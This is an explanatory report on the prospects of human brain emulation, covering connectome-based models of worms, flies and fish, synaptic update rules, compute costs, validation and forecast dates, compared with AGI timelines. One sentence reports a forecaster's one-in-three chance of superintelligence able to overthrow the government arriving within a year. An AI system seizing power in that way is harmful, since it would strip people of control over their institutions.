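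Small nervous systems can be hard to record. Schons explains that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width each second, while its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. In fruit flies, air-filled breathing tubes scatter light. One team surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole fly brain 28 times a second, but the images resolved depth only to about 10 micrometres, which is larger than most of the cell bodies.

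### Can wiring stand in for recordings?

If researchers can't record every neuron in a mammal, they will have to predict what the unrecorded ones do. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording neural activity in small animals and mapping the same animals' brains, both as completely as possible. Modellers would use the paired data to learn how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its responses. They could then apply what they learned to maps of larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

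The most impressive evidence comes from a model of more than 127,000 fruit fly neurons, published in 2024 by Philip Shiu, one of the report's co-authors, and others. They took the connections from the fly connectome and used predicted neurotransmitters to decide which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, using the fly's known response to sugar. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right.

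That is a remarkable result for a model with one fitted parameter, but the predictions concerned feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already knew well. The model's neurons also had no spontaneous activity, so most of the simulated brain stayed inactive. The result shows that researchers can use wiring to identify which neurons take part in a simple behaviour, but an emulation needs much more than that.

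In another 2024 study, led by Lappalainen, researchers modelled part of the fly's visual system using its known wiring and assuming that its function was to detect motion. They trained the model on film clips, without using neural recordings, and its simulated neurons came to prefer particular directions of movement, as the real ones do. This method depends on knowing what a circuit does, and nobody could specify that as clearly for much of the human brain.

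There is also some evidence from a vertebrate, the zebrafish. Vishwanathan and others built a simple model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons that help control its eyes. They took the wiring from one fish, but the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 others. This suggests that wiring shared by the whole species explains a good deal. It doesn't show that a wiring map could capture what makes individuals differ, which matters most for emulating a particular person.

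The strongest evidence against relying on wiring alone comes from the worm. Randi and others stimulated individual worm neurons with light and measured the effect on the rest, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Wiring maps that also label the relevant molecules might correct these predictions, but most existing maps lack those labels.

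Passive recordings may not be enough to show how even a small animal's brain works, because many different models can reproduce the same activity. Experimenters can rule out some of these models by switching neurons on or off and measuring what changes. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would be impossible, but only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. Pospisil and others estimate that testing only connected pairs would cut the work about ten-thousandfold. The reduction would be smaller if chemical signals between unconnected neurons matter as much in the fly as they do in the worm.

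For a mouse or a human, the date depends less on how fast recording improves than on whether someone finds a reliable way to infer function from structure, and we can't predict that from trends in cost or performance. Google's larval zebrafish should provide an early test on a nearly whole vertebrate brain once its map is finished. But the team sampled its neurons only about once a second, so even an excellent match between predicted and recorded activity would not test the timing of individual spikes.

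## What would still be missing once the data were affordable?

To build a working human emulation from affordable data, modellers would also need to know how neurons and synapses change with experience, which neither a wiring map nor a short recording shows. They would need tens of thousands of processors to run each emulation, and a way to check that it behaves like the original. The cost curves for brain mapping include none of this, so the date when a map becomes affordable is only the earliest date an emulation could arrive.

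The worm *C. elegans* shows how large the gap between a wiring map and a faithful emulation can be. At the recent price of roughly $100 per neuron, mapping its 300 neurons again would cost around $30,000. Researchers have had its wiring since 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated the worm.

### Fast responses and slow changes

Modellers usually reduce a connectome to a table of synapse counts. The table lacks the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess these values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them to recordings (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

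Existing models can partly reproduce how a neuron responds from moment to moment if they have good parameter values. Neuroscientists have had equations for this for decades, and even simplified versions match spikes recorded from real cells. It is still unclear whether a model can treat each neuron as a single point or has to divide it into compartments, which takes about 100 times as much computing.

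Update rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change with experience, are much harder to determine. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for only a few hundred milliseconds after a burst of spikes. Lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days to weeks. The slower changes depend on more of the cell's molecular machinery, including the production of new proteins, and scientists have measured them less well.

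A scan can't reveal these rules because it destroys the brain and captures only one moment. To observe the rules at work, researchers would have to follow individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, but the microscopes with enough resolution work only on dead tissue. Cultured neurons are easier to study, but they may not behave as they would in a living brain.

Most existing models therefore keep their synapses fixed. The sceptical 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that a human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. It could perhaps answer a short question, but it could not carry out a research project, which the safety case requires.

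Slightly wrong update rules might be harder to detect in an emulation than missing ones. The memo compares an emulation with such errors to a person on long-term medication. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, sleep loss impairs memory, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Yet patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo infers that small errors in the update rules would leave an emulation coherent but gradually change its personality.

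This is only an analogy, and it is partly reassuring, since most people on antidepressants remain recognisably themselves. But a drug acts on a brain whose other mechanisms still work, whereas a modeller's mistake could affect every synapse at once, with nothing to correct it.

### What would it take to measure the update rules?

Modellers would need a large collection of examples, each recording a neuron's type and initial state, the inputs it received and for how long, and how it changed. To collect these in the laboratory, technicians would grow neurons from stem cells in plates with hundreds of small wells and wait one to three months for them to mature. They would then stimulate the neurons, preserve them after a set time and read their molecular state under a microscope. This destroys the neurons, so each well provides only one measurement, which the memo estimates would cost about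 $30 to $100.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $0.5–1 trillion |

These figures come from the memo's appendices, which its author says an AI model mostly wrote. They are useful for orders of magnitude at best.

The number of measurements needed is even less certain than the price of each one. Suppose 1,000 types of neuron behave differently, and experimenters test each type in ten internal states, with ten input patterns and after ten delays. That makes a million combinations. Adding two more factors with ten levels each, such as the amount of a hormone and the activity of neighbouring cells, would raise the total to 100 million. Experimenters could skip most combinations if the factors act independently,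 but nobody knows whether they do.

Computer simulation of the molecules inside a synapse could replace some of the experiments, and it would show the whole course of a change instead of only the end. But it is extremely slow. The memo cites a simulation of about 1,000 molecules in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse forms. Ten seconds of biological time took roughly 2,400 hours on a single processor core. Simulating more of the molecules involved, over the minutes or hours in which memories form, would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per virtual measurement.

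According to the memo, people differ mostly in their wiring, so scientists might only have to pay to measure the rules once and could then reuse them for everyone. But in the enzyme example, a genetic difference seems to affect the rules themselves, so a project emulating a particular person might have to repeat some experiments on cells with that person's genes.

### Worms, flies and fish

Schons argues that an emulation must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulators such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and changes in wiring caused by that activity. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

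The most advanced worm simulation, BAAIWorm, connects a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces basic movement. Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm. Critics often cite the worm as evidence that a wiring map isn't enough for emulation. Schons fairly replies that data on the worm's neural activity are incomplete too, since the best recordings cover about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. The worm shows that affordable wiring data don't automatically lead to an emulation, but we can't tell from it whether complete data would.

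The 2024 fruit fly model, which got 91% of 164 predictions right with one fitted number, is more encouraging. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether the real wiring mattered. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fire in every run. With the connection strengths randomly shuffled, it fired in only one of 100 runs. The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons biologists had thought signalled attractive tastes would suppress feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed this.

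The 91% makes the model look somewhat better than it is, though. It includes a test of whether activating each of 106 cell types makes a fly extend its mouthparts. Only 14 did, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%, compared with the model's 95%. The model scored 84% on the remaining predictions, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

Some of the model's errors probably come from what it leaves out. It has no spontaneous activity, so, as Shiu and colleagues point out, an inhibitory neuron acting alone has nothing to inhibit. The model got some of these neurons wrong. It also failed on a neuron that seems to signal with neuropeptides, which it doesn't include. All its neurons have identical properties, and their shapes play no role.

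Flies are also easier to model than mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A model without update rules should therefore work better for a fly than for a mouse.

#### Flies with bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of this brain model controlling a simulated body. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when dust collects on it, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the parts fit together. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. The team used a handful of them to control speed, turning, grooming and feeding, and chose by hand how strongly each one acts. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies,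 move the legs. A model of the visual system is connected but barely affects what the fly does.

Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and other scientists objected. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a rebuttal by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network linking the two until the body walked. A worm has no legs, so a realistic walk is poor evidence that the brain model is accurate. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's model is not a full copy of a fly.

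The rebuttal is convincing about walking but less convincing about the switch from walking to grooming, which does depend on the fly's wiring in Eon's model. The 2024 study had already tested the grooming circuit without a body, though, so the video added little evidence.

Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus presented a more informative test in November 2026. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that they linked each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the model to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the model walked forward made it turn.

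This is better evidence than a realistic walk alone, because the researchers compared the model's internal activity as well as the body's movement. However, they used machine learning to fill in what the wiring does not determine, and the reported comparison covers only one group of neurons during steering. They also had not yet released the model for others to test.

Work on larval zebrafish is at a similar stage. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with simulated bodies reproduce the optomotor response, a reflex in which the fish swims along with its moving surroundings.

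### A human-sized simulation

Researchers at Fudan University have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 GPUs, the processors that also run most AI systems. One second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. The often-quoted figure of 1/120 of real time, which Schons dates to 2024, comes from the slowest of these speeds.

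The model's neurons are very simple, and most of its wiring is guesswork. The team scanned one of its own members with MRI, which shows roughly how strongly brain regions are connected, but not which neurons connect or in which direction signals travel. Software then generated individual connections to match the scans. The model has about 550 synapses per neuron, several times fewer than a real brain, and their strengths never change with experience.

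Lu and colleagues set those strengths by adjusting a smaller version with 200 million neurons until it reproduced the blood-flow signals in the subject's scans. The average correlation with those signals at rest was 0.93. This mostly shows that the adjustment worked, because the software kept tuning the model to the same signals used to test it.

They also ran a harder test, in which the subject rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team set the activity of the model's visual input area from the scans and let the signals spread through the rest of the model. The average correlation across the brain was 0.53, and ratings predicted from the model had a correlation of 0.575 with the subject's real ones. So the model captured something about how activity spreads between regions. But blood flow averages over enormous numbers of neurons, and many different wirings could produce similar results.

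The simulation is therefore more an engineering feat than a step towards copying a person. It showed that a large computer can hold and update 86 billion simple neurons.

### What would a human emulation cost to run?

The memo estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 data-centre GPUs like Nvidia's H100. At the central estimate of 20,000 GPUs, each costing $2 an hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

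Most of those chips would be needed for their memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the newest GPUs can do the arithmetic for a simplified model of a mouse brain in real time, but even that model takes up one to two terabytes of memory, and the GPU has only 0.288.

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. For each one, the computer has to store its strength, its target and, if it can learn, some record of its recent activity. The memo puts the total at about 3.5 million gigabytes, even with compact number formats. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone would require about 44,000 H100s, which the memo rounds to 40,000, while the arithmetic would need only about 5,000.

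Moving the data could be harder than storing it. A straightforward program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, and reading memory that often would take about nine million H100s. But neurons fire only a few times a second on average, so nearly all of those updates would change nothing. The memo assumes the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which avoids most of the memory traffic.

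The central estimate of 20,000 chips also assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation. If those synapses have to stay, the cost is about $80,000 an hour. These estimates come from the appendices that an AI model mostly wrote. Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 GPUs, but for the simplest kind of neuron. Both estimates draw on the same 2025 report.

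Communication limits how fast an emulation can run. Each chip holds only part of the brain, so it has to exchange spikes with the others before the next step. According to Schons, the Fudan simulation was slow mainly because its GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages. In the memo's design, each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, and updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons even without any messages.

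This matters for the safety case because Salamon's four thousand years of thinking time assumed a four-year lead and a thousandfold speed-up. At five times human speed, the same lead gives twenty years. More copies could work in parallel, but chips are scarce. The memo's projected world stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 is equivalent to 40 million H100s, and 1% of that would run about 20 emulations.

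Today's prices may not matter much if emulations are decades away, since memory will probably get cheaper. But running emulations far faster than human thought would also require much faster processors and connections between them, or a different kind of hardware.

### How would anyone know that an emulation is faithful?

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. The first standardised benchmarks test how well models predict an animal's future neural activity, but a wrong model can pass these tests. Realistic movement can also mislead, as the worm-brained fly shows. A stricter test is to switch off the same neurons in the animal and the model and compare the effects.

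These tests can take minutes, but testing the update rules takes as long as the learning. At the Fudan simulation's slowest speed, one simulated day would take about four months. Even in real time, an emulation would need a month to show how it changes over a month.

Testing a copy of a particular individual is harder still, because the scan destroys the original. Researchers could teach a mouse a maze before the scan and see whether the emulation remembers the route. They could then give the emulation a new maze and compare its learning with that of other mice. People could also answer questions about their memories and values before a scan. But nobody could observe how they would have changed over the following year, so it would be hard to tell an error in the update rules from an ordinary change of mind.

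If a team scans a human brain and then discovers that it failed to label an important molecule, it can't scan the same brain again, which is a strong reason to work on other species first. The small-animal data that Zanichelli and colleagues want to collect could show which biological details matter before anyone scans a whole mammalian brain. According to *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (Hamilton, 2026), a leading brain research centre is now shifting from fruit flies to *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish that could serve as a further step on the way to a mouse.

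Each species adds time because the work has to happen largely in order. Researchers need results from small animals to decide what a mouse scan should measure, and a working mouse emulation before they can responsibly scan a person. According to the memo, a cautious project might add monkeys in between. More microscopes would shorten each scan, and AI could speed up the analysis, but tissue still takes weeks to prepare and cultured neurons take months to mature. If the mouse emulation failed because of a missing molecule, the team would have to work out what that molecule does, scan another mouse and repeat the tests before moving on to a human brain.

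## When do forecasters expect a working human brain emulation?

Published forecasts for the first human brain emulation mostly fall between the late 2030s and the 2070s. The early dates come from people describing a project they would like to see funded, and the later ones come from a statistical model and a prediction platform. Forecasts based on project plans have a poor record in this field, so a date in the 2060s or 2070s looks more realistic than one in the 2040s. The forecasters also disagree about what counts as an emulation, which explains some of the difference between their dates.

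### Forecasts based on project plans

Schons, who led the work on the 2025 *State of Brain Emulation Report*, thinks an accurate, well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could exist between 2029 and 2034, given about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons bases the small-animal date on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by technology trends.

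Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer, the human one 20 to 50 years longer, and costs could easily be ten times higher. The human forecast therefore runs from the late 2040s, the headline date, to the late 2090s. It also relies on mapping costs falling much faster than they have in the past.

Schons's forecast is for an emulation of a generic human brain, because modellers would almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals. Schons treats copying a particular person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step. So even if the forecast came true on time, the emulation would not be a copy of a trusted individual, which the safety case needs.

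Participants at the 2024 Foresight workshop described by Rao gave earlier dates. They estimated that a detailed emulation built from a human connectome would take about ten years of research and five years of construction, and cost $2–4 billion. If funding had arrived in 2024, that would mean 2039, and later funding would push the date back. The workshop's summary table gives seven years and $1–2 billion for a "lo-fi" human model, which learns to imitate recorded behaviour and brain activity. Such a model is a simulation rather than an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. The working group on this route allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive human version. Rao describes all these numbers as ballpark estimates on which participants did not fully agree.

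### Where "50% by 2064" comes from

A more cautious forecast gives a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes this figure to the 2008 roadmap, probably by mistake. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded from their hardware estimates only that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models at the level of electrophysiology are detailed enough. The 2064 date matches Sandberg's later working paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and its researchers report correcting wrong citations, so they may have missed this one.

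A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats the process many times, in this case 100,000. In each run of Sandberg's model, emulation arrives when the slowest of three requirements is ready:

arrival date = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

- **Hardware:** The model picks a level of detail from the roadmap's eleven-level scale, centred on electrophysiology (the currents and voltages inside each neuron) with a standard deviation of one level. This determines how much computing power an emulation needs. The model then picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for how much computing a dollar will buy each year. Hardware is ready when the budget buys enough.
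- **Scanning:** Serious work begins at a random time within 30 years. Success then takes ten years on average, with a standard deviation of ten.
- **Neuroscience:** Learning to turn a scan into a working model begins at the same time as scanning, but its duration is far less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Among the runs of Sandberg's simulation that produce an emulation, half do so before 2064, the middle half do so between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% do so before 2040. In 20% of all runs, computing never becomes cheap enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%. That estimate assumes scientists can turn a brain scan into a working model, which Sandberg takes for granted because he sees no way to estimate the probability.

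The computing trend affects the date most. Sandberg's main version uses price data from Koh and Magee and fits a curve that eventually levels off. He also tried the same kind of curve on data from Nordhaus, and an exponential, which never levels off.

| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of successful runs | Runs that never succeed | Requirement most often last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
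| Levels off, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
| Levels off, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Hardware |

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an earlier version of the paper that used Nordhaus's data. He objected that the model forces the cost of computing to approach a permanent floor by about 2040. The criticism is fair, but Sandberg's version without a floor gives a much later median, because its steady exponential follows the slow long-run trend in computing, while the other curves reflect the faster progress after 2000.

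The level of detail matters nearly as much. In the 2008 roadmap, simulating a human-sized network of simple spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, and an electrophysiological model takes 10²². Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that moving from the simpler model to the more detailed one would delay affordable hardware by 14 to 26 years, depending on the computing trend.

Hardware may still be less of an obstacle than the model implies. Schons points out that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm *C. elegans* has. Yet no one has emulated the worm, which Schons attributes mainly to a lack of data. If the same is true of larger brains, the date of a human emulation depends mostly on the neuroscience requirement. Sandberg calls this requirement the hardest part to estimate, because researchers won't know which past projects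 it resembles until they know what kind of problem it is.

The model seems to make scanning too easy. It puts no limit on the scanning budget, and in an average run scanning is ready by about 2040. Sandberg says his model mostly combines his own guesses and that readers should take its predictions with "a great deal of salt". The 2064 date is best read as one well-informed person's consistently worked-out view in 2014.

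### Surveys and prediction platforms

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems with subjective experience. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people with no specific expertise. The survey asked them to divide 100% among the kinds of system that might become the first digital mind, with "never" as an option. A system counted only if it had at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

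Forecasters gave brain simulations a median 15% and mean 18% chance of coming first. They gave machine learning systems a median of 50%, and "never" 20%. If we leave out "never" and use the means, the chance that brain simulations come first is about 23%.

That figure is much higher than the chance of emulation arriving before capable AI, because the question was about consciousness. Someone who expects machine learning to outperform people without being conscious could give brain simulations a high probability and still expect them to arrive long after AGI. 89% of respondents thought digital minds of any kind were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The survey did not ask for a date for brain emulation.

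In autumn 2025, the prediction platform Metaculus' estimate for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, based on 173 forecasters. The range was January 2042 to 2207. Metaculus usually displays the middle half of its forecasts, which would mean roughly a one-in-four chance before 2042 and the same chance after 2207.

In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first form of human-level digital intelligence. To count, the emulated human must be functioning, lasting and sane, and must come from direct simulation of the brain's wiring. It must also precede any other digital system that equals or surpasses people in most or all core cognitive abilities. If neither exists by 2060, Metaculus will resolve the question as ambiguous, so the 1% applies mostly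 to futures in which one of them arrives by then. Forecasters also gave human mind uploading a 1% chance in a question by the user will_aldred (2024), part of a series about the world five years after AGI.

A market on another platform, Manifold, gave a much higher figure. *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* put the chance before 2040 at 10%. It requires a scan that captures at least 90% of a human brain's neurons, synapses and glial cells, and a running copy that preserves memory and personality. This should be harder than the emulation in Sandberg's model, which he gave only a 2.4% chance by the same year. Very few people have traded in the market, so its price is weak evidence.

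### How have earlier forecasts turned out?

The best-known failed forecast is Henry Markram's. In July 2009 Markram, who directed the Blue Brain Project, told the TEDGlobal conference that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain. By 2019 nobody had emulated the brain of a human or any other animal.

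Markram's ambition also helped to launch the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. After hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its direction and management in 2014, the project changed its leadership and broadened its aims. It produced brain atlases and the shared computing platform EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain. One respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey cited its EBRAINS branch among projects that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals". The project had largely stopped pursuing Markram's original goal well before it ended, so its failure to simulate a brain only partly reflects technical difficulty. Forecasts should still allow for such failures, because projects often fail by losing support.

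Forecasts for the worm were also too early. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project to record and model its whole nervous system, expected to finish in two to three years. He said he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, but it is still open in 2026.

The 2008 roadmap was more careful and gave no dates for its milestones, which run from a worm through an insect or snail that can learn, a small mammal and a large mammal to a human. But in a passage reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. Eighteen years later, nobody has completed a worm emulation. The roadmap also forecast emulations of simple mammals one or two decades before mid-century, a period that begins in 2030.

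The roadmap did date its hardware forecasts. It projected that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for the simple spiking model, in 2008 based on the trend for supercomputers or in 2023 based on the trend for ordinary computers. The Frontier supercomputer reached that speed in 2022 and cost about $600 million, so the forecast based on ordinary computers was almost exactly right and the one based on supercomputers was about 14 years early.

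Some forecasts have been too pessimistic. Crick wrongly believed that nobody could map a cubic millimetre of brain, and Wellcome's estimate of proofreading costs already looks too high. Forecasts for parts of the problem have missed in both directions, while those for a complete emulation have been far too early.

This pattern is to be expected because an emulation can't work until its last requirement is met. Suppose there are three requirements, and each independently has a 50% chance of being met by 2045. The chance that all three are met by then is only 12.5%. A planner who makes a fair estimate for each requirement and then announces the latest of the three dates will usually be too early. Sandberg's model avoids this mistake by calculating the latest date separately in every run. But it can't include requirements that nobody has thought of yet, and that omission probably makes its dates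 somewhat early.

### How large a correction?

Sarma and colleagues say that AI experts habitually predict AGI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they are asked. Forecasts of brain emulation don't cluster this way, and the predicted wait depends mainly on the forecasting method.

| Forecast | Made in | Human emulation expected | Years ahead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | 2009 | 2019 | 10 | Project plan |
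| Rao's workshop | 2024 | About 2039 | 15 | Project plan |
| Schons | 2026 | Late 2040s | About 22 | Project plan |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 2073 | 48 | Many forecasters |
| Sandberg | 2014 | 2064 | 50 | Statistical model |

Sandberg co-chaired the workshop that produced the 15-year estimate, but his own model gave 50 years, so the difference isn't simply between enthusiasts and sceptics. A project plan describes how long the work would take if the money came and each step succeeded, which is useful to a funder. To turn the plan into a forecast, someone has to allow for the chance that the money doesn't come or a step fails.

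The record of past forecasts is too small to give a precise correction. Markram expected to need ten years, and at least 17 have passed. Dalrymple expected to need two or three, and at least 15 have passed. Neither goal has been reached, so the actual waits will be more than 1.7 and 5 times as long as forecast. These two forecasts may be unusually bad, though, because people remember bold promises better than modest ones. Doubling the expected wait is a mild correction for forecasts based on project plans. It moves Schons's forecast to between 2032 and 2042 for small-animal emulation and about 2070 for human emulation, and the workshop's forecast for human emulation to about 2054.

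Sandberg's model and the Metaculus forecast shouldn't get the same correction, because neither predicted date has arrived and both methods already allow for delays. Schons's corrected date of 2070 falls between those two dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the Metaculus forecasters may well have read Sandberg's paper. A median in the 2060s or 2070s therefore seems reasonable for a generic human emulation, if one is possible at all. An emulation of a particular person would probably come later.

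An emulation before 2040 looks very unlikely. Researchers would have to complete emulations of a small animal, a mouse and a human in 13 years, when they haven't completed one of a worm in the 40 years since its wiring diagram appeared. Metaculus implies a one-in-four chance of a human emulation before 2042, so its estimate looks too high if research continues at its present pace. Some of those forecasters may expect AI to do much of the research. In that case, past delays would be a poorer guide, because people did nearly all the research in those years.

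## How likely is an emulation to arrive before advanced machine learning?

Advanced machine learning will very probably arrive first. If the first human emulation is expected around 2070, it has about a 1% chance of arriving first on the shorter AI forecasts and about 11% on one of the longer ones. Using Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s would raise those chances to 4% and 30%. All four figures depend on assumed error ranges, but emulation becomes more likely to arrive first only if machine learning stalls for a couple of decades and brain mapping gets cheaper much faster than it has so far.

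### What AI forecasters expect

Most of the prominent forecasts from late 2026 put advanced machine learning at around 2030, but they use different thresholds, some of which are harder to meet than matching human experts at most cognitive work.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years of October 2026, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for this by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could match experts at most cognitive work and still fail that test, so on his view advanced machine learning could arrive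 before AGI.

His co-founder Shane Legg starts from a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" is also capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. AI that matches experts would fall between these two thresholds, which suggests it would arrive between 2028 and the early 2030s.

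张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI could surpass the top human experts at all computer-based cognitive work in three to four years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he changed his mind recently, mainly because AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want new concepts, while an AI company mostly wants training methods that work, which it can test by experiment.

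Other forecasts are even shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the world's best human team working without AI. The forecast covers one profession, but they expect progress everywhere else to speed up afterwards. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, again if nobody slows progress (interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*).

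Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, the main sceptic here, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation in the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, puts that chance above 50%. They disagree mostly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI software very quickly without more computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for this feedback loop is too weak to justify high odds. Full automation is a stricter standard than matching experts at most cognitive work, so his median date for matching experts could be earlier than 2040.

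Some safety researchers already plan around the early dates. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) found it plausible that by 2030 developers would build AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore focused on safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, and noted that some approaches with firmer guarantees might not be ready in time.

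### What the measurements show

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that this "time horizon" has historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. At the historical rate the horizon grows a little more than threefold a year, and at the 2025 rate more than sixfold.

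Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, has also found faster progress since 2024. AI may now be causing some of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

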